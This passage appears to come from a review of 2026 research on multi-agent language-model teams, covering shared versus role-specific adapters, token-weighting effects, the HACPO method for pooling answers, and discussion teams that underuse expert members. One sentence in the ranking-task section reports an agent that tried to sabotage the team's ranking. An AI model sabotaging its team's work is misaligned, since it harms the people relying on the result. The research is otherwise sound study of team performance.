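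They attribute the shared policy's win on OlympiadBench to overlap between the two mathematical roles, which would let each role learn from the other's data. But the roles overlap just as much in the larger model, where the shared policy lost on both AIME contests and led by only 0.2 points on OlympiadBench. The AIME results are imprecise because each year's contest has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

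On Plan-Path, training a separate policy for each role produced strong specialisation but almost no measured gain. With the smaller model, the two policies solved 96% of the tasks, and so did one shared policy with role prompts. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the two policies, the success rate fell to 6%, so each had learned a job that the other could not do.

### One reward for every role

In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closer to the common-reward setting because every role receives the same reward for a correct final answer. They trained three workflows on mathematics and code, using Qwen3 models of three sizes and one training run per combination. In Voting, three agents answer independently and an aggregator produces the final answer. In Orch-Workers, an orchestrator makes a plan, three workers attempt the problem and a synthesiser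 writes the answer. In Eval-Opt, an evaluator can send a generator's answer back for revision.

Role-specific adapters learned faster and usually reached a higher peak. As a third case for Voting, Zeng and colleagues trained one adapter to answer problems alone and then copied it into every role. The table shows accuracy in percent, and Zeng and colleagues treat differences below about 2 points as ties.

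| Task | Model | Role-specific adapters | Shared adapter | Adapter trained alone, then copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.6B | 28.5 | 28.3 | 32.1 |
| Mathematics | 1.7B | 50.9 | 46.5 | 50.2 |
| Mathematics | 4B | 68.2 | 59.4 | 71.0 |
| Code | 0.6B | 13.1 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Code | 1.7B | 18.9 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
| Code | 4B | 32.2 | 29.7 | 35.8 |

A team that uses the copied adapter in every role also has a shared policy. In mathematics with the 4B model, this team scored 71.0, so one set of weights can outperform the role-specific adapters. The shared adapter scored only 59.4, which means its learning shortfall is at least 11.6 points. Its 8.8-point deficit against the role-specific adapters is therefore not evidence of a policy gain.

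Zeng and colleagues trace much of the shortfall to training that gives each token in a short output more weight than each token in a long one. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. The loss for each output is an average over its tokens, so if an aggregator writes 50 tokens and a voter writes 5,000, each of the aggregator's tokens counts 100 times as much as each of the voter's. With a shared adapter, the roles that write short final decisions can dominate the updates, and the roles that solve the problems learn slowly. Reweighting the roles let the shared adapter learn as fast as the role-specific ones and reach the same peak.

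It also gave the shared adapter the main weakness of separate adapters, a decline after the peak. Three voters produce three times as many outputs as one aggregator, so a separate voter adapter takes three optimisation steps for each aggregator step. The voter adapter's outputs can become more random and less accurate. Merging the three steps into one delayed the decline.

Only Eval-Opt with role-specific adapters did better than copies of the adapter trained alone, in mathematics at every model size and in code at the two smaller sizes. In mathematics, its evaluator learned to send back answers that had hit the 5,120-token limit, and its generator learned to finish them on the next turn. Much of this advantage came from the extra tokens, because a single agent closed most of the gap at the larger sizes when Zeng and colleagues gave it a longer limit.

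### Sharing experience without acting together

Models can also learn from one another without forming a team. In *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained different models on the same mathematics problems and let each learn from the others' checked answers. Each model works alone after training, and no reward depends on what two models do together, so there is no labour to divide and no heterogeneity gain to measure.

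The HACPO method lets separate models pool their experience, which is one of the main benefits of a shared policy. It adjusts for differences in ability. If one model solves 60% of problems and another 30%, the weaker model doubles the weight of the stronger one's answers, and the stronger model halves the weight of the weaker one's. HACPO also gives less weight to answers that the learning model would have been unlikely to write.

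On average, HACPO scored 3.6 percentage points higher than training each model alone with twice as many sampled answers. For Qwen3-4B, training with a more capable version of the same model raised average accuracy from 63.5% to 75.5%, but pooling the answers without HACPO's adjustments lowered it to 58.3%. The method requires the models to work on the same task, because a generator could not directly learn how to write answers from a searcher's queries.

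### Using what the members know

Another kind of team combines existing models with different strengths. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested such teams without training any weights. Four models discussed each problem for four rounds and then took a majority vote. Pappu, El and colleagues compared the team's score with the score from always picking a member whose own answer was right.

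The teams fell short of the perfect-selection score by between 6.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, and 41.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the team scored 28%, one percentage point below its best member, while perfect selection scored 47.5%. The team scored 36% when the researchers told it which member had the most expertise on each problem. With this information, the teams beat their best member on four of the five benchmarks.

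Perfect selection is also a very demanding standard, because it counts lucky guesses as successes. If four models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right about 1 − (3/4)⁴ ≈ 68% of the time, but the models could not work out which guess was right by discussing them.

Teams most clearly failed to use expertise in ranking tasks, such as ordering survival equipment by importance. One agent received all the expert information, yet the team did worse than that agent even when everyone knew which agent was the expert. In two of the three tasks, teams did significantly worse when the other agents proposed more compromises. Larger teams also fell further behind the expert. The tendency to compromise may also explain why one agent that tried to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

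Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, found that a team can learn to combine its members' knowledge better while their weights stay fixed. One member reviews past discussions and proposes new rules for who speaks, in what role and with what information. The researchers keep up to ten sets of rules that work well on training problems. On a new problem, the team tries each set, and one member chooses among the resulting answers. They tested one team on mathematics and physics and another on knowledge and logic:

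| Average score (%) | Mathematics and physics | Knowledge and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Best member | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| Three copies of one model, same rules | 56.0 | 70.9 |
| Mixed team | 66.7 | 72.8 |
| Perfect choice among members' own answers | 59.0 | 79.6 |
| Perfect choice among the team's answers | 75.2 | 87.9 |

The mathematics team solved more problems than it would have by always picking the best of its members' individual answers, so discussion produced correct answers that no member had given in those individual attempts. In one problem, o3-mini found the method but miscounted, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked the result. But the team made many more attempts than the members did in that comparison, so the members might have solved some of the same problems individually with more attempts.

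The mixed team's 10.7-point lead over three copies of o3-mini suggests that using different models helped. But the comparison favours the mixed team because the rules came from its own discussions, and some of them assigned jobs to suit particular models. On knowledge and logic, the mixed team led the copies by only 1.9 points.

That second team often produced a correct answer and then failed to choose it. To study this problem, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues showed ten other models pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong, and asked them to pick the right one. Across eight benchmarks, the teams improved more over their best member where these models recognised correct reasoning more easily, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation does not isolate the effect of how easily correct reasoning is recognised, because the four largest improvements all came from the same team on competition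 mathematics. Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues leave open whether making correct reasoning easier to recognise within one task would raise a team's score.
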